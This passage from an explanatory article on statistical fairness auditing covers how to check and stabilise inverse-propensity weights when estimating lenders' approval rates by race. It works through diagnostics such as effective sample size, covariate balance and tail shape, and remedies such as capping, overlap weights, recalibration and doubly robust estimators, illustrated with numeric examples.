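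Li and colleagues want to skip the refit because resampling can break overlap by chance. If only two members of the group have a certain combination of covariates, about 14% of resamples contain neither of them. A flexible model may then estimate a zero or extremely small propensity for everyone with those covariates. The standard error can therefore be unstable even though the original data satisfied overlap.

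Wainstein and Hazlett (2026), in *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables*, distinguish the two bootstraps by the variation each is meant to measure. Refitting the weights in each resample measures how much the estimate would vary if the auditor drew a new set of people from a larger population. Keeping the weights fixed is meant to measure how much it would vary if the same people kept their groups and covariates but received new outcomes. It overstates that variation, because resampling also changes which people are in the data. The lender's research applicants represent a larger population, so the lender should refit the weights. Wainstein and Hazlett make an exception for weights from matching, where a bootstrap that repeats the matching can give invalid intervals.

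The sandwich estimator, the alternative to resampling, is a formula that adds the uncertainty from fitting the propensity model to the uncertainty in the outcomes and accounts for the relationship between them. It is much faster, but someone has to derive it separately for each kind of model. Li and colleagues report that it can become hugely inflated or impossible to calculate when overlap is poor, and that some software leaves out the fitting step when the propensities come from machine learning.

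None of these methods works when the estimate's variance is infinite. Ma and Wang note that the standard bootstrap then fails, with or without refitting, so they use subsampling. They repeat the analysis on many smaller samples and divide each result's deviation by its own standard error. The spread of those ratios approximates the lopsided distribution of the estimate, so the auditor can build an interval without assuming a normal curve or knowing how quickly the error shrinks.

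## Which checks reveal bad weights, and what do they miss?

With bad weights, a group may not resemble the population it should represent, or may resemble it only because very few people carry most of the weight. Most checks detect only one of these problems. An invented dataset of 400 applicants, 100 of them in group b, illustrates this.

| Income | All applicants | Group b | Approved in group b |
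|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Middle | 200 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| High | 100 | 40 | 36 (90%) |

Group b's raw approval rate is 60%, and its rate standardised for income is 0.25 × 20 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.25 × 90 = 67.5%. Suppose the auditor tries three propensity models.

- **Straight line:** a logistic regression on income, coded 1, 2 and 3. Group b is equally over-represented at both ends, so the best slope is zero. Everyone gets a propensity of 0.25, and each member of group b gets a weight of 4.
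- **Bands:** a separate propensity for each income band. The weights are 2.5, 10 and 2.5.
- **Bands and language:** preferred language also enters the model. Of the 200 middle-income applicants, 181 prefer English, and only one of them belongs to group b. The other 19 prefer another language and all belong to group b. The one English speaker gets a weight of 181 and the other 19 get a weight of 1. Language makes no difference in the other bands.

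| Check on group b's weights | Straight line | Bands | Bands and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights (should be near 400) | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Effective sample size (ESS) | 100 | 64 | 4.8 |
| Share held by the largest weight | 1% | 2.5% | 45% |
| Standardised difference in mean income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standardised difference in the middle-income share | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated approval rate | 60% | 67.5% | 76.5% or 31.5% |

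The straight-line weights have the highest effective sample size (ESS) but leave the estimate at the raw rate. Only the middle-income row shows the problem, and an auditor who compared mean incomes would miss it. The third set of weights balances income perfectly, but its estimate is 76.5% if the lender approved one particular applicant and 31.5% if it didn't.

### Overlap and concentration

Checking the inverse-propensity weights requires records that include A, so the lender can do it only on its research sample. A good first check is to plot the estimated propensities π̂_b(x) in separate histograms for group b and everyone else. The warning sign is a range near zero that contains many other applicants but hardly any members of group b. A logarithmic axis helps because propensities of 0.05 and 0.005 look alike on a linear axis but give weights of 20 and 200.

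The histograms can overlap well even when the model is wrong. The straight-line model puts all 400 applicants at 0.25, so its two histograms coincide. Some analysts also compare the histograms after weighting. In *Early initiation of prophylactic anticoagulation for prevention of COVID-19 mortality*, a study of hospital patients, the weighted distributions overlapped nearly perfectly. Calibrated propensities tend to produce that result even if the model omits an important covariate.

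The next check is the share of the total weight held by the largest weight and by the top 1% of weights. *Teaching hospitals and their influence on survival after valve replacement procedures* reports a 75th percentile of 1.64 and a maximum of 504.91, so a summary of typical weights would have missed the extreme ones. There is no standard limit for this share. Linden drops any record that holds more than 10% of the total weight in one of the estimators, but that figure is an analyst's choice. Reversing one applicant's decision moves the estimate by that applicant's share of the weight, so an auditor who cares about gaps of 3 points can set the limit below 3%.

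The effective sample size (ESS) summarises how unequal the weights are, and the auditor should compute it separately for each group. Suppose the ESS is 3,000 for group a and 85 for group b, and each group's weights add up to 4,000. Pooling the weights gives an ESS of about 331, which hides how imprecise the estimate for group b is. No minimum ESS applies to every audit, but the auditor can work one out from the precision needed. For a rate near 50%, a margin of error of ±5 points at 95% confidence requires an ESS of about 384.

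None of these measures can detect large weights that are missing from the sample. In the earlier example, the sample could by chance include no members with a propensity of 0.001.

### Do the weights add up?

The inverse weights of each group should add up to about n, the number of records in all groups together. How close is close enough depends on the ESS. With the true propensities, the standard deviation of the sum is about

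n × √(1/ESS − 1/n).

With 4,000 records and an effective sample size (ESS) of 500 for group b, the sum of the group's weights has a standard error of about 167, so a sum below about 3,670 or above about 4,330 suggests that the propensities are wrong. With an ESS of 85, the sum could miss 4,000 by 20% even if the weights are correct.

Weights that sum to about n are only weakly supported by that check, because errors can cancel. If the model estimates a separate propensity for each combination of covariates, and every combination includes a member of the group, the weights sum to exactly n regardless of which variables the model omits.

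The equivalent check for stabilised weights, which have P(A=a) in the numerator, is that they average about 1. *Causal effect of chemotherapy received dose intensity on survival outcome* reports averages between 0.97 and 0.99 for four propensity models, so this check gives no reason to prefer any of them. But the largest weight ranged from about 5 to 7 across the models, and the reported standard deviations imply an effective sample size (ESS) of between 59% and 69% of the sample.

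The check that weights average about 1 is easy to apply to the wrong weights. *Identifying high-risk combinations of metformin during COVID-19* reports weighting patients by plain inverse probabilities, finding that the average weight was not near 1 in any comparison, and switching to stabilised weights. With two treatment groups, plain inverse weights should average about 2, because each group's weights add up to about the total number of patients, so an average far from 1 was no sign of a fault.

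### Are the covariates balanced?

The purpose of inverse-propensity weights is to give a group the covariates of the whole population, and the auditor can check this directly. For each covariate, the standardised mean difference (SMD) is

SMD = (weighted mean in group b − mean among all applicants) / standard deviation among all applicants.

For the middle-income band under the straight-line model, this is (0.2 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.6. Many programs compare two groups with each other instead. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (Noma, 2026) divides the difference between their weighted means by √((s_a² + s_b²)/2), where s_a and s_b are the groups' standard deviations before weighting, so the weights can't change the scale.

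An SMD between −0.1 and 0.1 is usually considered acceptable. Noma calls this a common convention and cites Austin and Stuart (2015). The anticoagulation study used a limit of 0.2. Neither limit guarantees a small error in the approval rate. If approval rises by 15 percentage points for each standard deviation of income, an SMD of 0.1 in income leaves an error of about 1.5 points, which is half of a 3-point gap between groups. An SMD can also fall outside the 0.1 limit by chance when the propensities are right, since its standard error can be about 0.11 with an ESS of 85.

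Weighting sometimes makes balance worse. In the teaching-hospital study, age group was not among the four variables with standardised differences above 0.1 before weighting, but it had the largest difference afterwards, at 0.27. In *Energy Balancing Weights for Mediation Analysis* (Odaka and Sakamaki, 2026), weights from logistic regression raised the standardised difference for race in a US health survey from 0.28 to 0.47. Auditors should therefore report each standardised difference before and after weighting.

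An SMD compares only means, so squares, income bands and combinations such as low income with high debt are worth checking too. Even weights that perfectly balance a long list of covariates can give poor estimates. In *Inverse Probability Weighting of Count Exposures in the Presence of Missing Data*, Danka, Bone and colleagues (2026) tested a method that chooses weights to remove all correlation between the covariates and the exposure, a count of distress symptoms. Because some of the weights were extreme, the estimates were biased and the confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely.

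### Are the smallest propensities right?

Inverse weights depend most on the smallest propensities, so calibration needs checking there. The auditor takes held-out records, selects those with the lowest predicted propensities, and compares the sum of those predictions with the actual number of group members in the selected records.

Suppose 500 records have predicted propensities for group b between 0.01 and 0.03, adding up to 10. If 18 of the 500 people belong to group b, the predictions are probably too low, because the count would typically differ from 10 by only about 3 if they were right. The typical propensity would then be nearer 0.036 than 0.02, and the typical weight nearer 28 than 50.

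This check is weakest in the range that matters most, because that range has the fewest members. Any count from 4 to 16 would be consistent with the predictions, so the model could be wrong by half without the auditor noticing. A wider range includes more members, but errors at different propensities can then cancel out.

Membership weights are proportional to π̂, so an error of 0.02 matters about as much at a propensity of 0.5 as at 0.03. The auditor should therefore check calibration over the whole range.

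### The shape of the tail

The largest weight in a sample gives little idea of how large the next one might be. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, estimate this by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights. With S weights, they use the largest S/5 or 3√S, whichever is fewer. For the lender's 1,000 members of group b, that would be the top 95. The distribution's shape parameter k measures how slowly the tail decays.

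| k | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Vehtari and colleagues found the weighted average very stable |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | The variance is finite, but the error grows as k approaches 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | The variance is infinite, but smoothing the largest weights still gave useful estimates |
| 0.7 to 1 | Estimates improved too slowly with more data to be practical |
| Above 1 | Even the average weight is infinite |

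The limits at 1/2 and 1 follow mathematically from the distribution, while the limit of 0.7 comes from simulations. A later version of the 0.7 limit depends on the number of weights, S. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives it as 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), up to a maximum of 0.7, which works out to 0.5 for 100 weights, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for more than about 2,200.

For inverse-propensity weights, k is 1/γ, where γ is Ma and Wang's measure of how common small propensities are.

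Vehtari and colleagues designed the check for computer simulations, where an analyst who gets a bad k can draw more samples or choose a better starting distribution. The lender has a fixed set of applicants. With 100 members in a group, the fit uses 20 weights, and a correction for small samples pulls the estimate of k towards 0.5. The check also doesn't test whether the weights are correct. In the income example, the straight-line weights are all equal, so there is no heavy tail for the check to detect.

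### Cutting the largest weights to see what happens

Another check is to cap the largest weights at several levels and recalculate the estimate each time. Whether to keep a cap is a separate decision. In the earlier group of 1,000, for example, 990 people have a weight of 2 and an approval rate of 80%, and ten have a weight of 100 and an approval rate of 20%.

| Cap on the weights | Estimated approval rate |
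|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 50 | 68% |
| 20 | 74% |
| 2 | 79% |

Noma treats a large change under modest alternative limits as a warning that the result depends on sparse data. In this example, the entire difference comes from ten applications. An auditor who tries only one or two percentile caps can miss this. Capping at the 99.5th percentile changes nothing here, while capping at the 98th moves the estimate to 79%.

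The common limits on weights are conventions. Noma's software caps weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles by default. *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison* uses the 95th percentile, calls it "somewhat arbitrary", and suggests lowering the limit progressively. *Financial toxicity and psychological distress in cardiovascular non-cancer multimorbidity* caps weights at 10, based partly on a visual inspection.

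*Estimation of the marginal effect of regular drug use on multiple sclerosis* plots the estimate for weight limits from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile. This is good practice when some weights exceed a million, as they did there. It then presents the lowest estimate, an odds ratio of 6.03, as the most conservative. But the lowest estimate isn't necessarily the closest to the truth, and its 95% interval of 3.54 to 10.3 doesn't include uncertainty about which limit to use.

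An estimate that barely changes with the cap is only mildly reassuring. The straight-line weights give the same estimate under any cap above 4, yet that estimate is 7.5 points too low.

### When a low effective sample size is misleading

Odaka and Sakamaki compared two ways of building weights and found that the set with the much lower effective sample size gave the less variable estimates. They were splitting the effect of a treatment into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through an intermediate variable. The weights are similar to the path-specific weights of Chikahara and colleagues.

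One method estimates propensities with boosted trees. The other, energy balancing, chooses weights without a propensity model, making the whole weighted distribution as close as possible to the target. It measures closeness by the energy distance, which compares the average distance between records from the two distributions with the average distance between records from the same one. This measure is zero only when the distributions are identical.

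The table gives results for 2,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 people each, about 700 of whom are treated. The true direct effect is 10 and the true indirect effect is 5.

| | Energy balancing | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Median ESS | 234 | 649 |
| Standard deviation of the direct effect | 0.62 | 2.69 |
| Standard deviation of the indirect effect | 0.47 | 1.63 |
| Average error in the direct effect | +3.9 | −10.7 |
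| Average error in the indirect effect | −6.1 | −0.8 |

The ESS formula treats all variation in the outcome as noise. In this simulation, the outcome's standard deviation is about 42 overall but only 1 among people with the same covariates and intermediate variable. Nearly all the variation between samples therefore comes from chance differences in the mix of people, and energy balancing removes much of it by matching the target distribution in every sample. With a standard deviation of 42, an ESS of 234 would suggest a standard error of about 2.7 for a single average, but the actual standard error was 0.62 for a difference between two averages.

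The ESS is still a fair measure of how heavily an estimate depends on a few people, but it can't show which of two weighting methods is more precise. To compare precision, an auditor needs to repeat the whole procedure and see how much the estimates vary. The bootstrap is the natural way to do this, though Odaka and Sakamaki note that its validity is unproven for their method.

A lender should expect a smaller benefit. Approval is a yes-or-no outcome, and people with the same recorded income and debt often get different decisions, so better balance can't remove most of the noise. In the earlier example of 2,980 people, fitting the weights to the sample cut the standard error from 6.1 points to 4.4.

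Low variability didn't make the estimates accurate, either. The average estimate of the indirect effect with energy balancing was −1.1, which has the wrong sign. The bias was slightly larger with 1,000 people than with 500. The method did much better in a second set of simulations, where it had the smallest overall error for every effect under the main outcome model.

### Checks without group membership

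The lender can look for signs that the old propensity model no longer fits, although it can't compute balance or calibration by group for this year's applicants.

The simplest check is to compare each covariate in the two datasets and count the new applicants who fall outside the range of the training data, since the propensity model is extrapolating for them. The lender can also compare the distributions of π̂_b(x). If the average rises from 0.25 to 0.35, group b's estimated share of applicants has risen from 25% to 35%, and the lender can consider whether known changes in its marketing or branches could explain the increase. A stable average doesn't prove that the model is still right, because applicants with the same covariates may now be a different mix of groups.

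If the lender uses transport weights, they should average about 1 over the training records, and the weighted training covariates should match the new ones. A common mistake is to test for a difference, find none, and conclude that the two match, when the sample may simply have been too small. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections*, puts the burden of proof the other way round:

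1. Fix the weights, and choose which averages must match and how closely.
2. As new applicants arrive, calculate an interval for each average in the new population.
3. Confirm balance only when every interval lies entirely within the chosen tolerance of the weighted training average.

The intervals are wide enough for the lender to check after every application and stop at any time. If the match is outside the tolerance for any feature, the chance of ever wrongly confirming the match is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. This protection requires many applicants. For ten features on a scale from 0 to 1, Choi's simplest formula gives intervals of about ±10 points after 1,000 applicants and ±1.7 points after 50,000. The weighted training averages are also uncertain because they come from only 4,000 records, so the lender probably couldn't confirm a match to within 3 points.

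Choi also describes a rougher check, which multiplies the transport weights of the new applicants. If the product tends to grow as more applicants are included, the weighted training data are closer to the new population than the unweighted data. In the two-neighbourhood example, the weights of 0.5 and 1.5 are right if 25% of new applicants come from the high-income neighbourhood. If the true share is 10%, the product grows even faster, although the weights correct for only part of the change.

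The lender can also apply the transport weights to all the training records and compare the resulting overall approval rate with this year's actual rate. A large difference means that something other than the covariates has changed. But the check can miss important changes. When members of group b moved into the high-income neighbourhood in the earlier example, the true gap changed sign, while the overall approval rate was 39% instead of the predicted 38.5%, a difference too small to detect reliably with an estimate based on 4,000 records.

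### Asking a small sample

The most informative check is to ask a random sample of this year's applicants for their race, where the law permits it. If 100 of 400 sampled applicants belong to group b, the margin of error for that group's approval rate is about ±10 points. This is too imprecise to replace the weighted estimate, so the sample is more useful for testing the assumptions behind the weighting.

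First, the lender can compare the number of group members in the sample with the number the model predicts, which is the sum of the predicted probabilities for everyone in the sample. If the model predicts 100 members of group b, a count below about 83 or above about 117 would be evidence that the model is out of date.

Second, the lender can estimate the covariance that biases membership weights by averaging the product of A − π̂_a(x) and Y − μ̂(x) across people. Here A is 1 for members of group a and 0 for others, and μ̂(x) is the predicted approval rate for people with covariates x. In the two-neighbourhood example the covariance is −0.021. With a sample of 400, the standard error is about 0.01, and the lender would detect the problem a bit more than half the time. With 800 people, it would detect the problem nearly nine times in ten.

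Refusals that depend on both race and the lender's decision would distort this sample too.

### A problem that no check of the weights can find

Propensities and weights are calculated only from group membership A and covariates X. The histograms, sums, SMDs and tail shapes therefore cannot show whether members of one group are approved more often than other people with the same covariates.

In the earlier example of a lender with two neighbourhoods, group b's approval rate is 10 points higher than group a's in each. A second lender could have the same applicants and the same overall approval rates of 73% and 27%, but favour group a by 10 points in each neighbourhood.

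| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| High income: group a, group b | 70%, 80% | 76%, 66% |
| Low income: group a, group b | 20%, 30% | 34%, 24% |
| True gap (a minus b) | +10.0 | +26.8 |
| Gap from membership weights | +18.4 | +18.4 |

The two lenders have the same propensities, weights, effective sample sizes and standardized mean differences. Their unlabelled decisions are also the same, so even unlimited deployment data can't distinguish them. The auditor can tell them apart only with records that contain both A and Y, and a check on those records tests outcomes rather than weights.

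Standardised rates from inverse-propensity weights don't have this problem, because the lender knows both the group and the outcome of the people it weights. Interpreting those rates causally would still require assuming no unmeasured confounding, and Noma points out that balance on measured covariates can't establish that.

### What to report

New York City's Local Law 144 already requires some disclosure from companies that use automated hiring tools. According to Tomar's summary, a bias audit must report results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, along with the source of the data and the number of people whose category is unknown. Auditors may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data.

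Tomar proposes a broader standard with nine items for audits that choose among methods of making a model fairer. Three cover what the audit compared and the rule for choosing. Three cover how much results change when the audit is simply rerun, how many people have a recorded group, and who is most likely to lack one. The last three cover combined groups such as black women, the accuracy for the worst-off group, and how often a different group becomes the worst-off.

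The least familiar item is the rerun, which repeats the audit with complete data and no fairness method. In Tomar's tests, one fairness method appeared to change which subgroup was worst off in 73% of the cases flagged as harmful. But the rerun changed it in 58%, so most of the apparent effect was instability. Tomar has not yet tested the standard with regulators or other readers of audits.

A lender that estimates approval rates by weighting could adapt these ideas by reporting:

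- which quantity it estimated, for which population, and adjusted for which covariates
- how many records include race, when and how it collected them, and how many people declined to answer
- the unweighted and weighted rates for each group, with intervals that allow for fitting the weights
- each group's size, ESS and largest share of weight, and its worst SMD before and after weighting
- how far the estimate moves with other caps, another reasonable propensity model, or a different random split into folds
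- for membership weights, any evidence about whether approval differs by race among people with the same covariates.

The estimates also need a stated minimum group size. Tomar leaves out groups with fewer than 25 records, but a rate near 50% based on 25 equally weighted people has a margin of error of about ±20 points. Unequal weights widen that margin, so the minimum for weighted estimates should apply to the effective sample size.

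A finding might then read: "Standardised for income and debt, group b's approval rate was 58% (95% interval 49% to 67%). This estimate uses 1,000 members of the group but is about as precise as one from 120 equally weighted people. Capping the largest 1% of weights raises the estimate to 63%."

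## What can be done about unstable weights, and at what cost?

In the earlier example, 990 of a group's 1,000 labelled members have a weight of 2 and ten have a weight of 100. The ten represent 1,000 of the 2,980 applicants, so they hold about a third of the total weight, and the effective sample size (ESS) is 85. Suppose this time the lender approves 30% of members with common covariates and 90% of those with the rare ones. The standardised rate is (1,980 × 0.3 + 1,000 × 0.9) / 2,980, or 50.1%.

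If those ten weights are correct, an auditor who wants to rely less on the ten people can either describe a different population, in which people like them are less common, or learn about the 1,000 from another source, such as a model or new records. If the weights are wrong, better weights may solve the problem with few drawbacks.

### Rescaling the weights

Normalising the weights keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 without changing the target. *Comment* (Robins, Sued and colleagues, 2007), a reply to a paper on doubly robust estimators, includes an extreme case. In one simulated sample of 1,000, a record with an observed outcome had an estimated propensity below 1 in 17,000. If that record were an approved applicant, it alone would raise an unnormalised approval rate above 1,700%.

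Normalising the weights introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. Robins and colleagues show that no exactly unbiased estimator can guarantee an estimated rate between 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no outcome, and they consider staying in that range more important than exact unbiasedness when weights vary a lot. But normalising doesn't make the estimate depend on more people. If the other weights in that sample added up to about 1,000, the extreme record would still have more than 90% of the total weight.

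Stabilising multiplies every weight by P(A=a), which is 1,000 / 2,980, or 0.336, in the running example. This doesn't change the normalised average or the ESS, even though the smaller weights look safer. The factor matters if an auditor also caps the weights, because a cap of 20 on stabilised weights is equivalent to a cap of about 60 on plain ones.

### Capping the largest weights

Capping, or truncating, replaces each weight with

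min(1/π̂_a(x), c),

where c is the cap. With a cap of 20, the ten people's weights fall from 100 to 20 and the ESS rises from 85 to 597. The estimated approval rate falls from 50.1% to (594 + 180) / 2,180, or 35.5%. Its margin of error is about ±3.8 points, so the auditor would report a fairly precise interval that is nowhere near the true rate.

The capped estimate is correct for a different population, one in which each person with a propensity below 1/c counts as only c · π_a(x) of a person. Here the 1,000 people with rare covariates count as 200, so their share of the population falls from 34% to 9%.

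Capping can still reduce the typical error if it lowers variance a lot and adds only a little bias. In this example, with approval rates near 50%, the cap reduces the error if the rates for common and rare covariates differ by less than about 20 points. But the auditor has only ten applications with rare covariates, so the estimate of their approval rate has a margin of error of about ±31 points. The sparse data that motivate the cap are therefore not enough to show whether it would help.

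A fixed cap also causes a bias that does not shrink as the auditor collects more records. Researchers have therefore developed methods that choose the cap from the data, as van der Laan and colleagues note.

### Changing the population openly

Trimming drops everyone whose propensity is below a cutoff, both from the group and from the population the group represents. With a cutoff of 0.05, the target in the example becomes the 1,980 applicants with common covariates, and the estimate of 30% is correct for them. If the auditor drops the ten members but reports 30% as the rate for all 2,980 applicants, the estimate is off by 20 points.

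Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, advise against removing records with large weights when the target is the whole population. In their setting, some people's outcomes are missing because they didn't respond, and the respondents with the smallest propensities to respond provide the best information about those people. The ten members here correspond to those respondents.

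Overlap weights avoid a sharp cutoff. With two groups, each member of group a gets the weight 1 − π_a(x) and each member of group b gets π_a(x), so no weight can exceed 1. Both weighted groups then represent a population in which a person with covariates x counts in proportion to π_a(x) · (1 − π_a(x)), which is largest where the groups mix evenly and close to zero where one group is rare. If the propensities come from a logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood to the same records, the two groups' weighted covariate means match exactly.

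| Weights | ESS | Share of weight on rare covariates | Estimated approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity | 85 | 34% | 50.1% |
| Capped at 20 | 597 | 9% | 35.5% |
| Trimmed below 0.05 | 990 | 0% | 30.0% |
| Overlap | 991 | 2% | 31.2% |

The methods in the last two rows do very well on precision, and they often make sense in a medical study, where doctors may care most about patients for whom either treatment is a realistic choice. In an audit, the people these methods remove or down-weight may be the ones the audit is about. Suppose 97% of applicants in a neighbourhood belong to group b. Members of group a have a propensity of 0.03 there, so a cutoff of 0.05 removes the whole neighbourhood from the comparison. Overlap weighting counts each of its applicants less than an eighth as much as an applicant from an evenly mixed neighbourhood. If the lender rejects nearly everyone from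 that neighbourhood, the rejections will have little or no effect on either estimate.

A similar remedy for transport weights is tempering, which raises each weight to a power α between 0 and 1. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* points out that this also changes the target to a blend of the old and new populations. In the two-neighbourhood example, the weights of 0.5 and 1.5 describe a population with 25% of applicants in the high-income neighbourhood. With α = 0.75, the weights become about 0.59 and 1.36, and the share in that neighbourhood rises to 30%. In the paper's test on a prostate cancer registry, tempering seemed to help with small samples but not with large ones.

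### Recalibrating the propensities

Some large weights are simply mistakes. Suppose a model sorts 300 applicants into three sets of 100, with the following results.

| Predicted propensity | Actual members | Weight before | Share after recalibration | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 100 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.03 | 4 | 33.3 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.09 | 5 | 11.1 | 0.05 | 20 |

The 15 members should represent 300 people, but the original weights add up to 789. Isotonic regression replaces each prediction with the actual share in its set, pooling sets where necessary so that the share never falls as the prediction rises. The first set has a share of 6% and the second 4%, so the method pools them and gives both 5%. The third set already has a share of 5%. Every member's weight becomes 20, and the weights add up to 300.

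van der Laan and colleagues apply this to inverse-propensity weights. They predict each person's propensity with a model that has not seen that person's record, run one isotonic regression on all the predictions, and invert the result. In each pooled block, the members' weights then add up to the number of people in the block. A block at the bottom with no members has a share of zero and would need an infinite weight. No member receives that weight, so the calculation still works, but a weighted average of outcomes then leaves those people out. An auditor should count them.

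Recalibration corrects how high or low the predictions are without deliberately changing the target. It keeps the predictions in the same order, so it can't repair a model that ranks people wrongly. It also can't shrink a large weight that is correct. In the running example, ten of the 1,000 people with rare covariates belong to the group, so recalibration would still give a propensity of 0.01 and a weight of 100.

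The evidence comes from simulations by van der Laan and colleagues, each with 4,302 records and covariates from a study of infant health. They estimated treatment effects with doubly robust estimators, which also model the outcome. For the four settings with poor overlap, the table gives the typical error, followed by how often a 95% interval contained the true effect.

| Propensities | Setting 18 | Setting 20 | Setting 22 | Setting 24 |
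|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 0.18 (25%) | 0.22 (56%) | 0.22 (18%) | 0.25 (53%) |
| Limited to 0.01–0.99 | 0.24 (0%) | 0.26 (21%) | 0.28 (0%) | 0.30 (16%) |
| Platt scaling | 0.10 (68%) | 0.14 (87%) | 0.14 (32%) | 0.17 (84%) |
| Isotonic regression | 0.07 (95%) | 0.18 (92%) | 0.12 (79%) | 0.22 (92%) |

Fixed limits on the propensities worsened the results in every setting. Choosing the limits from the data gave the same results as using no limits. Isotonic regression had the best coverage throughout, but Platt scaling, which corrects the predictions with a two-parameter logistic curve, had a smaller typical error in two of the four settings. Platt scaling's estimates were more biased but varied less. With good overlap, recalibration performed about as well as the other methods.

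### Solving for balance directly

Balancing weights make a group's covariates match the population's without fitting a probability and inverting it. Shen, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Forest Kernel Balancing Weights*, use a version that reweights an untreated group to resemble a treated one. For the lender, the equivalent is to choose weights for group b that are non-negative, add up to 1 and minimise

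(sum over covariates of [weighted mean in group b − mean among all applicants]²) + λ · (sum of w²),

with every covariate scaled to a variance of 1. Because the weights add up to 1, the sum of their squares is 1/ESS. The formula therefore trades imbalance against effective sample size, and λ sets the exchange rate. Shen and colleagues set λ to the share of the outcome's variance that the covariates don't explain. If the covariates say little about who gets approved, perfect balance is worth less and steadier weights are worth more.

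Ben-Michael and colleagues explain why this still targets the same quantity. The true inverse-propensity weights are the only function of the covariates that balances every feature of the covariates, so an analyst can estimate them either by modeling the probability or by seeking balance directly. Balancing every feature is impossible in a real sample, and any imbalance in a feature that affects approval biases the estimate.

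The choice of features is therefore the weak point. In the earlier dataset of 400 applicants, balancing only mean income would leave the estimate at the raw rate of 60%, not the correct 67.5%. Shen and colleagues derive features from the data by training a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome. Two people count as similar if the trees often sort them into the same final branch, and the weights balance a summary of those similarities. In simulations, this gave smaller errors than standard similarity measures that ignore the outcome.

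Balancing doesn't help much when the group really has few members of some kind. In the running example, exact balance on rare covariates still requires putting a third of the weight on the same ten people. Even with λ = 1, their share falls only from 33.6% to 32.8%. If no weights of zero or more can produce a match, for instance because every member of the group earns less than the average applicant, the method returns the closest match. Allowing negative weights would permit an exact match, but only by extrapolating, and the estimated approval rate could then fall outside 0 to 100%.

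### Adding a model of the outcome

An auditor can also predict how the lender would treat members of group a with given covariates. Write μ̂_a(x) for an estimate of P(Y=1 | A=a, X=x), fitted to the group's known members. The simplest use is to average μ̂_a(x) over all applicants. This involves no weights, but any error in the model goes straight into the answer. The doubly robust, or augmented, estimator adds a weighted correction:

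(1/n) · sum over all records of { μ̂_a(x) + [1(A=a) / π̂_a(x)] · (Y − μ̂_a(x)) }.

Suppose the model correctly predicts a 30% approval rate for members with common covariates but predicts 60% instead of 90% for those with rare ones. The average prediction is 40.1%. Nine of the ten members with rare covariates were approved, three more than predicted. Each has a weight of 100, so the three extra approvals add 300 / 2,980, or 10.1 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the true rate of 50.1%.

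The target is still the standardised rate. If both models are wrong, the large-sample error in the estimate is

E[ (π_a(X)/π̂_a(X) − 1) · (P(Y=1 | A=a, X) − μ̂_a(X)) ].

The first factor is zero if the propensities are right, and the second is zero if the outcome model is right. When both are slightly off, their product is smaller than either error. Ben-Michael and colleagues explain the same idea in terms of balance, where the weights now have to balance only the outcome model's errors instead of everything that affects the outcome.

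But the first factor divides by π̂, so it can be large. If the auditor estimates the rare propensity as 0.02 instead of 0.01, the factor is −0.5 and the estimated approval rate is 5 points too low. If the auditor estimates the propensity as 0.001, the factor is 9. The three extra approvals then add 101 points, for an estimated approval rate of 141%.

The estimate also still depends on a few people after the correction. If the outcome model is held fixed, reversing the decision on one of the ten moves the estimate by 3.4 points, the same amount as without the model.

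### The dispute over two wrong models

In 2005, Heejung Bang and James Robins recommended routine use of doubly robust estimators because they give an analyst two chances to be nearly right, one from a model of the outcome and one from a model of the chance of observing it. Kang and Schafer tested these estimators when both models are moderately wrong. They simulated an outcome with a true mean of 210 that was missing for about half of the people. Four variables determined the outcome and the chance of observing it, but the analyst saw only distorted versions of them. The resulting models still looked reasonable. In one sample, the outcome regression explained 81% of the variance and the standard diagnostic plots showed little sign of a problem.

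Robins and colleagues reran the simulation with more estimators. The table gives the typical error when both models are wrong.

| Estimator | 200 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the regression's predictions | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Inverse-propensity weights, not normalised | 66.3 | 203.6 |
| Inverse-propensity weights, normalised | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Doubly robust, standard form | 13.0 | 83.9 |
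| Doubly robust, correction normalised | 7.4 | 13.9 |
| Doubly robust, regression fitted with the weights | 3.8 | 3.3 |

The standard doubly robust estimator did far worse than the regression it was meant to improve, and the gap widened with more data. A few samples with enormous weights cause most of the error, which is why Kang and Schafer got 157 where the rerun got 84. But enormous weights don't explain all of it, because the median error, which the worst samples barely affect, was also larger than the regression's, at 5.3 against 1.2 with 1,000 people.

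Kang and Schafer found that using the same faulty propensities more coarsely gave smaller errors. With 1,000 people, sorting them into five bands by propensity and averaging across the bands gave a typical error of 3.2, compared with 12.1 for normalised weights. Replacing logistic regression with a propensity model less sensitive to outliers roughly halved the error from weighting.

Robins and colleagues accepted these results but disputed the conclusion drawn from them. Robins and Wang had warned in 2000 that a regression may be preferable when weights vary greatly, as the weights in this example did. In a typical sample, the largest inverse propensity was 80 among people with an observed outcome and 1,800 among the rest. The example also suited regression unusually well. The hidden variables predicted the outcome almost perfectly, leaving about 1/195 of its variance unexplained, and a straight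 line happened to extrapolate well to people unlike those observed. When Robins and colleagues reversed which half of the outcomes was missing, regression did worse than every doubly robust estimator they considered.

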